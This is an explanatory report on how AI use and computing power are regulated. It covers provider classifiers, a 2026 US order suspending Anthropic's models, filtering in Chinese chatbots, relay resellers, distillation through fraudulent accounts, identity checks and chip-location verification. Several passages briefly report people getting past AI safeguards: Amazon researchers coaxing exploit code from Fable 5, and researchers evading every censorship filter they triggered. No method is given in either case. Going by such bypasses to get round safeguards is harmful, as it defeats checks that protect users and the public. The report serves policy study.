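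Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Someone guessing the topic of a conversation from the size of encrypted messages faces the same trade-off. But the provider works from the actual text, and its false alarms deny a user one answer from the newest model rather than the whole service, as a network block would.

Other safeguards look for patterns in past use, so providers must keep records. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data with Fable 5. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), this change "carries real costs for us with customers".

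Having the text doesn't guarantee that a company will catch misuse. In written testimony to a US Senate committee in April 2026, Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, said the leading American companies had had mixed success at this but were improving. They also have to weigh preventing misuse against making their products easy to use.

### Two models withdrawn in an evening

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

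On 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a government order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script stopped getting answers at 9:59 pm Eastern time, a little over four and a half hours after the order arrived. Anthropic cut off users everywhere, including those with VPNs, a far wider reach than that of any network block described so far.

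But the order was meant only for foreigners. Anthropic's records didn't show users' citizenship, and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut out Americans as well. Spanish internet providers also overblocked, though for a different reason, when they blocked lawful sites because pirates used the same addresses. An internet provider would have done no better than Anthropic, because a connection doesn't show nationality either.

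The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier. In more than 99% of cases it blocks the technique Amazon reported, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards, whereas in the Grok cases Malaysia and Indonesia had relied largely on the company's assurances.

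The withdrawal may not have made anyone much safer. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check. An order to one provider leaves people free to use another. The government did also ask OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, Sobhan (2026) reported for Deutsche Welle in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

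The government never published the June order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. Under that law the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. It has done so fairly often for chip sales to China, but had never used the power this broadly. The order took only a private letter, whereas a British regulator has to persuade a court that blocking a site is proportionate. Anthropic said the government should be able to stop unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

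### Florida's case against OpenAI

On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as part of a lawsuit that accuses the company of deceptive and harmful practices. According to Scribner (2026), in *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT*, the state wants OpenAI to keep minors off ChatGPT and limit its human-like features while the case proceeds. It also wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures that a third party has approved. The court had not ruled when Scribner wrote.

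OpenAI could make ChatGPT sound less human without knowing anything about its users. It would have to know people's ages to keep minors out, and which users are in Florida to confine the changes to that state. Scribner points out that it could make the changes nationwide, in which case a Florida court would affect users in states that never asked for the changes. A court order about new models has little to do with Florida's users, since it concerns work that OpenAI does before anyone can use the model.

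Other states regulate what chatbots do. Illinois bars AI from providing mental-health treatment independently but allows some supporting uses, and Nevada forbids AI systems from posing as mental-health providers. A network filter couldn't enforce either rule because it can't distinguish a therapy session from homework help. The AI provider can at least try to enforce them, though companies may challenge such laws in court, and federal law could override some of them.

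### How Chinese chatbots filter answers

Chinese regulators rely on the provider more than American ones do. In September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China said the companies behind Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had tightened their review of their chatbots' output, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Stanciuc's *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (2026) reports that a new rule forced ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to withdraw their AI companion apps in July 2026.

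The best evidence of how the filtering works comes from *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a study by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They tested five chatbots between 9 and 16 March 2025. With three experts on Chinese censorship, they wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. An automated browser typed all 240 versions into each chatbot five times, starting a new chat for every question.

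The researchers also decrypted the traffic between their browser and the chatbot, as an employer can on its own laptops. They could then compare what the chatbot sent with what appeared on the screen to find the stage at which a filter had acted.

| Chatbot | Company | Questions blocked at least once, of 240 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | Baidu | 186 | 78% |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | 117 | 49% |
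| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 88 | 37% |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 62 | 26% |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 14 | 6% |

These percentages come from questions that experts chose because they might trigger censorship, so they don't measure how often ordinary users encounter blocking. The study also counted only filters outside the model, which a model trained to give bland or official answers would seldom set off, so Doubao's low figure doesn't mean that it answers freely.

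All five chatbots could reject a question before starting to answer, or cut off an answer while the model was writing it. When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao rejected a question before answering, it did so in all five attempts. Four of the five chatbots rejected a question about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989.

Filters on answers were inconsistent. Of the 349 questions that triggered one at least once, only 29 did so every time, probably because the model words its answer differently on each attempt. The filters also acted late. When asked who leads China, Qwen sent a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, which its website then replaced with a content warning. Because chatbots send answers a little at a time, a filter may act after the user has started reading.

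The researchers eventually found a way around the filters for every question that had triggered one at either stage. Provider filtering can therefore be bypassed, but it is much more precise than China's network filter can be with encrypted traffic. The authorities had to block all of Wikipedia to suppress some of its articles, whereas Qwen can withhold an answer about Tiananmen Square and still help the same person with a recipe.

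The filtering in Chinese chatbots also affects people outside China. When Ablove and colleagues accessed the chatbots from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, the filters on questions behaved just as consistently. Barnes and colleagues had warned that changes made at the server can affect users everywhere, and in this case Chinese rules applied to people in countries that hadn't adopted them.

### Refusing customers by country

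Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A geographic restriction like this normally relies on the user's IP address, so a VPN weakens it much as it weakens a national block. Bao and colleagues found that OpenAI's early restrictions had little visible effect on Chinese scientists.

A provider can look for other evidence, such as a phone number or payment card, but a company has more ways than an individual to get around a restriction. Ant Group and ByteDance reportedly reached Claude through overseas subsidiaries, VPNs and cloud services such as Microsoft Azure, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. An overseas subsidiary may have a real office, local bank account and local IP address, so Anthropic would have to find out who owns it. *Anthropic tightens controls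 as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) reported that Anthropic responded by stepping up its detection.

### Relays

People in China without a foreign subsidiary can buy access from a relay, a reseller that passes users' requests to an AI service they could not reach directly. A relay typically pools many accounts and issues its own keys to customers. The AI provider can still read every request, but the requests all appear to come from the relay, so it can't easily tell how many people are using an account or where they are.

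*80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 such relays in eight days of scanning and later counted more than 80,000. The first 10,867 were spread across 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so a provider couldn't deal with the problem by asking one or two hosts for help.

Team Cymru also studied a group of relays in the United States. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 of them. Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API, uploading about 58 times as much data as they downloaded. That might indicate large-scale automated querying, but it could also be ordinary programming, because coding assistants tend to send long files and get short replies. The researchers couldn't tell which it was because they couldn't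 read the requests.

Anthropic could read them but couldn't see the Chinese addresses behind the relays. Team Cymru has given the affected providers the relays' addresses, which they can now compare with their own records. Network measurement can therefore help a provider enforce its rules without decrypting or blocking anything. But this requires a company that can watch connections across many networks, and that company could follow other people's connections in the same way.

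Chinese authorities also object to relays. On 8 June 2026 the Ministry of State Security warned developers that some relays lacked proper qualifications and stored users' data without adequate encryption, so sensitive information could leak or end up for sale. It also raised concerns about unauthorised cross-border data transfers (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). Two weeks later, the state-run China News Service ran a story headlined *AI中转站，面临整治“风暴”* ("AI relays face a clean-up 'storm'") (中新网, 2026).

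Team Cymru still recorded traffic from the trade more than two months after the warning. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes a Beijing office building where, according to one occupant, six of roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude. China has more power over companies in Beijing than any American AI provider does, so its difficulty stopping the trade suggests that providers won't get rid of relays on their own.

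### Accounts used to copy a model

Some of the heaviest users of these channels want to copy the model. They send it huge numbers of questions and train a cheaper model on the answers, a technique called distillation. AI companies legitimately distill their own models, but the leading companies forbid customers from using the technique to build competitors.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could probably reach that number, so most of the accounts may not have stood out. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy Claude with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic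 banned an account, another took its place.

Anthropic says it noticed the copying because many accounts were sending near-identical requests about the same narrow skills. A request to act as an expert data analyst looks innocent unless coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. Anthropic then matched addresses, payment methods and other account data to particular companies and, in DeepSeek's case, to individual researchers. It caught MiniMax while the copying was still going on. No internet provider could have done this, because it would have needed to read the encrypted requests and compare them across accounts.

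Detection didn't stop the copying, however. OpenAI told a US House committee that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from, and its memo suggests that its countermeasures had not ended the problem (Taipei Times, 2026). In September 2026, three US agencies warned that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from American models since 2024 (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026).

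The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips. But OpenAI and the US agencies describe much the same behaviour. The accused companies were also well funded and had a strong reason to persist, so the episode is a poor guide to how well a provider could enforce a rule against ordinary users.

### Checking identity

Providers could respond by checking who their customers are. After the June order, law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. If Anthropic had already checked users' passports, it might have kept serving Americans that evening.

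Ablove and colleagues found that China's chatbots commonly require users to enter a code sent to a phone number, and many accept only numbers from a few countries or from mainland China alone. Mainland numbers are linked to identity cards, so a provider or the police could trace most conversations to a named person.

An identity check confirms who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. A relay could pay people to open accounts, or buy accounts that have already passed the check. Team Cymru believes that the sellers who supply relays exploit promotional offers and possibly stolen logins. Checks would raise relays' costs and help a provider notice one person opening dozens of accounts, but a relay could still share each verified account among many customers.

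Everyone else would also have to hand over identity documents. A company that stored passport details with conversations would have a record of what named people had asked about their health, marriages and politics. A thief or government that obtained this record would learn far more than from a list of email addresses. Some people would stop asking sensitive questions, and people without suitable documents would lose access. An outside firm could check the documents and tell the provider only that the customer qualifies. This would keep names separate from conversations, but someone would still hold the documents.

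Identity checks are easier to justify when they cover few people. Anthropic strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudulent accounts exploited most. It also limited Mythos 5 to selected partners. Requiring a passport from everyone who wants help with a letter would expose many more people's personal data for a much smaller gain.

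### Models without a provider

None of these controls applies to an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computer, because no company checks the questions or can close an account. The filters that Ablove and colleagues measured are part of the hosted chatbots and are missing from the open versions of the models. The open versions may still refuse some questions because of their training, but researchers have cheaply removed safety training from open models such as Llama 2.

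Ablove and colleagues note that Chinese companies' open and closed models rival popular American ones in benchmark rankings. Anthropic warns that models copied through distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It adds that if their makers release them openly, dangerous capabilities could spread beyond any one government's control. This warning is about Anthropic's competitors, but the same loss of control follows when any company openly releases a capable model.

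A company that builds an open-weight model into its product becomes a provider. If an American travel site runs a Chinese model for its customers, American regulators can order the site's owner to filter answers or switch the model off. Large models also need expensive hardware, which many users rent, and the companies renting it out have some idea of how much they use. The main gap in enforcement is individuals and small groups running models on their own machines, and it widens as smaller models improve.

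Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because every copy customers used ran on machines it could control or reach through its cloud partners. A company that has published a model's weights can take down the download page, but people who already have the files can keep using and sharing them.

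## What network measurements can do for rules on computing power

Training a new frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, unlike running a published one. Governments can regulate training through those chips and the buildings that house them, without reading anyone's internet traffic. Network measurements can still help governments check where exported chips are, what a data centre is training and how much computing a customer is renting.

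### Why training doesn't hide in internet traffic

The revoked US reporting order set its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, rates its H100 chip at just under a quadrillion operations a second, and a large training run might get a third of that. At that speed, finishing 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days would take about 39,000 H100s. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, they would draw about 55 megawatts, roughly what 45,000 American homes use.

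During training, each chip works on part of the model and constantly exchanges results with the others. This traffic is enormous, but it runs over cables inside the building, or over private fibre if the company uses several buildings, so encrypted DNS and ECH don't affect what a regulator can learn about it. Instead of measuring traffic, a regulator can use sales records, electricity contracts and customs declarations. As Sastry and colleagues argued, chips are much easier to count than algorithms or data.

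Counting chips when they leave the factory isn't enough, though, because buyers can resell them, move them or rent them out.

### Locating a chip by how fast it answers

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and smugglers route some through other countries. Sending a chip a message and timing the reply is one way to check whether it is still where its buyer said it would be.

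A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance, and the signature identifies the chip. The server then measures how long the round trip took. Anyone may read the message along the way, since only its timing matters.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The signal has to travel out and back, so the greatest possible distance is half the round-trip time multiplied by that speed. With a 10-millisecond round trip, each leg takes at most 5 milliseconds, and the chip must be within 1,000 km of the server. For a server in Singapore, the results look like this:

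| Round trip | Greatest distance through fibre | Where the chip could be |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | Singapore and the nearest parts of Malaysia and Indonesia |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | As far away as Jakarta, but not in mainland China |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | Shenzhen, among many other places |

A cheat could use radio or laser links through the air or space, which carry signals faster than fibre. But even at the full speed of light, a signal can travel at most 1,500 km and back in 10 milliseconds. The southern tip of Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so it would still be out of range.

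A VPN doesn't defeat this check, because it can only lengthen the signal's journey. A smuggled chip can therefore seem farther away than it is, but it can't seem nearer unless another device with its key responds in its place. The check's reliability depends heavily on how hard it is to extract the key from the chip.

Slow replies are much harder to interpret. Cables rarely run straight, and routers add delays, so a chip sitting legally in Singapore might take 30 milliseconds to answer a badly connected server there. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, but a slow result doesn't show whether the chip was smuggled. Every extra millisecond, including any time the chip spends signing, adds 100 km to the possible distance. The method also works poorly near a border. Hanoi is only about 150 km from China, so even a 2-millisecond reply to a server there could come from a chip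 in either Vietnam or China.

A chip that doesn't respond might be in China, or it might be broken or switched off, so someone has to go and look. Even if a chip passes every test, it may be running work for a customer that US law was meant to keep from using it.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exporters verify where advanced chips end up. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the draft would allow inspections of facilities, attestations by companies or location signals from the chips. It would not require location signals, the toughest of these options.

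The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), a blogger who says she has no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Commerce Department would choose among the options and that any one of them would satisfy the requirement. The department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement. The bill describes on-site audits only as "periodic", and Rehman objects that inspectors need to arrive at random or at very short notice, because otherwise a company can move the evidence first. Timed messages would help, since a server can send one at any hour.

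The bill was one of three chip-security bills that negotiators were still considering in mid-November 2026 for inclusion in the annual defence authorisation act. The act's final text was due in December.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that the tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when asked to confirm his account, so the evidence for this assurance is his recollection.

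Nvidia's own conduct is better evidence. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. Nvidia introduced it in 2025, and it now covers more than 100,000 data centre chips. Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites in person.

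Reuters reported in December 2025 that the software would estimate a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet services can. That may be enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but it is unlikely to identify a building. The software runs on only a small share of Nvidia's data centre chips, of which the company sells millions a year. Most of the early users presumably had nothing to hide. The new requirement will be a harder test because it will cover companies that didn't volunteer.

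### Checking a rival's data centre

If two governments agreed not to train models above a certain size without testing them for dangerous abilities, each would want to check the other's data centres. Location checks wouldn't help much, because a government could break the agreement without moving any chips.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed that software built into chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to show inspectors how it had produced that snapshot, without revealing their secrets. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could assemble a large hidden stock. The scheme exempts consumer computers and doesn't rely on recording network traffic.

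Inspectors under such a scheme would need to examine few chips. If a country had 100,000 declared chips and used 5% of them for a forbidden run, inspectors who picked 60 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one from that run. If the run used only 1% of the chips, they would need to pick about 300 for the same chance. This calculation assumes that every chip is declared and that nobody has tampered with its records. Each condition is harder to ensure than a random sample.

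*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through programmes for whistleblowers. The paper proposes several because a state might defeat one without defeating the rest. One type of monitoring device would record the data travelling between chips. Inspectors could then compare a sample of the recording with what the operator said the chips were doing, by repeating some of the calculations on computers that both sides trusted.

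Nobody could store all of this traffic. An H100 in a typical large cluster has a 400-gigabit-per-second network connection, which at full speed would fill more than 4,000 terabytes of storage a day. A more practical recorder would keep random samples and a cryptographic hash of the rest. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it is practically impossible to find different data with the same fingerprint. If an inspector later asks about a particular minute, the operator has to produce data that matches the recorded fingerprint, so it can't substitute an invented, innocent version.

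*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), examines how states could check compliance with several possible agreements. Harack and colleagues argue that governments may refuse to sign an agreement if they can't tell whether others are complying. They approach the problem as security engineers would, by asking how a state might cheat. A state also has legitimate reasons to limit inspection, because its data centres may hold valuable models, private data and military work. It therefore needs a way to show that it is complying without revealing what the agreement doesn't cover.

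A recorder at the edge of a data centre would collect less information, but it would also put fewer secrets at risk. By measuring how much data enters and leaves, it could limit how closely the site can work with others on one large training run. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes more than 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit link, which is far too slow for chips that need to exchange updates every few seconds. But developers are reducing how often separate groups of chips need to communicate. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained language models on groups of chips that exchanged up to 500 times less data than usual. Those models were small, but a limit that rules out joint training today may not do so in a few years.

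### Trusting the recorder

Encryption defeats an internet provider's filter because neither the sender nor the receiver wants to help the provider. In an arms-control inspection, the data centre's owner has agreed to help and holds the keys, so it can decrypt a sample for the inspectors or let them place the recorder where the data is unencrypted. If the owner refuses, the other party to the agreement learns that it is not cooperating. An internet provider can't infer that from an ordinary encrypted connection.

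The inspecting state then has to decide whether to believe what the recorder contains. There may be cables with no recorder on them, chips missing from the declared list, or an owner who feeds the device false traffic. The owner has to worry that the device is secretly sending the owner's most valuable models abroad, or could sabotage the data centre. Each side would distrust a device built by the other. They might build it together or take apart randomly chosen copies, but they would have to agree on a design simple enough for both to understand fully.

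A government that could examine every large AI system on its territory to satisfy a treaty could also use that access against domestic critics or competitors. Baker and colleagues think their approaches need safeguards against abuse and the concentration of power.

The equipment an international agreement would need isn't ready. Companies have long been able to buy devices that copy traffic from a cable, which they use to find faults and attacks on their own networks. Devices for an agreement would have to keep up with the connections between AI chips and resist tampering by the people who own the building, and a hostile government would have to trust that they do both. In 2025 Baker and colleagues said that some of the technologies they described had yet to be built or stress-tested. No published trial appears to have tested such devices in a working frontier data centre while a rival government's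 experts tried to fool them. Nvidia's location software is much closer to routine use, but locating chips is a much simpler task.

### What cloud companies have to know

For years, US export controls largely ignored chip rental. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that they didn't cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy a restricted chip could therefore rent one in another country instead of smuggling it in.

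Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling that kind of access to Chinese companies, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR. Location checks would not have caught this, because the chips could stay in a permitted country.

The department changed course in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires exporters to have a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China or certain other countries, most of them under US arms embargoes. The same applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. Data centres that already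 had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or face possible export restrictions.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is roughly its top speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold, or fewer of Nvidia's newer chips. At a third of their top speed, 760 H100s would need more than 12 years to complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The rule therefore covers customers far too small to train a frontier model from scratch, and many who only want to run one.

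A cloud company can apply the threshold even to customers who use confidential computing, which encrypts their data while the chips process it, because the company still knows how many chips they have rented and for how long. But it also has to find out who they are, because the rule requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. Anthropic had the same problem with Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries.

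Network links also affect how the rule counts chips. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and workloads as a unified whole. Without this provision, a provider could spread 3,000 chips over five buildings and stay below the limit in each. To enforce it, officials may need to know how much data moves between buildings, which the provider can measure on its own network.

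The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or videos. To rely on the exemption, a data centre operator has to know what its customer is doing as well as who the customer is. Usage patterns can help, because large training runs tend to keep many chips busy together for weeks, whereas use of a service that answers users rises and falls over the day. But the two have become harder to distinguish, because developers now train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems, which involves much the same work as answering users. A cloud company might have to rely on the customer's description and check it for inconsistencies.

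The bureau also added licence requirements for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the required reports are filed. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so details such as the threshold could change.

The rule's legal basis is less settled than its text suggests. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about earlier remote-access arrangements "contestable". Nvidia is applying the rule worldwide but also supports efforts in Congress to give it explicit statutory authority, which would make it harder to challenge in court and harder for a later administration to abandon.

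### Identity checks for other customers

The remote-access rule concerns ownership and large customers, and doesn't require providers to identify everyone who rents computing power. The Commerce Department proposed a general identification requirement in January 2024. American cloud companies, and foreign resellers of their services, would have had to verify foreign customers' identities, keep details such as payment methods and IP addresses, and report foreign customers who trained certain large models. President Trump removed part of the proposal's legal basis when he revoked Executive Order 14110, although an order from January 2021 still supported the identity checks. The proposal does not appear to have become a final rule.

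A more recent bill, the Cloud Security Act, would require less of cloud companies. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, introduced it on 26 June 2026. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, the news agency IANS reported in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). This might help a company that worries about breaking its customers' confidentiality, but it would do little about the sort of provider the November rule targets, which profits from not asking questions.

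Even a strict identity rule would produce weak evidence about small customers, who can use VPNs and resellers to hide their identities, as chatbot users do. Large customers have a harder time staying anonymous because a provider wants to know who will pay for several hundred chips.

### How little hardware a trained model needs

Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, which is the main limit on everything above. An open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, each compressed to half a byte, takes up about 15 gigabytes of memory, so it fits on a good gaming graphics card. A trillion-parameter model compressed the same way needs about 500 gigabytes. Seven H100s have enough memory for that, and H100s are commonly sold in servers of eight. One such server has about 1% of the computing power at which the American remote-access rule begins to apply.

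If regulators lowered the threshold, they would soon be checking universities, hospitals and small businesses. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of advanced chips, and Shavit leaves out consumer devices. Both are right not to propose monitoring home computers, which would be about as intrusive as the pervasive surveillance that the internet's engineers set out to prevent.

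Export controls can slow down misuse that requires many chips and make it more expensive, such as when a government wants to run a powerful model for millions of people or keep thousands of AI agents working at once. They can do little about a fraudster who writes convincing emails with one model on one machine, or a teenager who uses a downloaded image generator to make fake nudes of a classmate.
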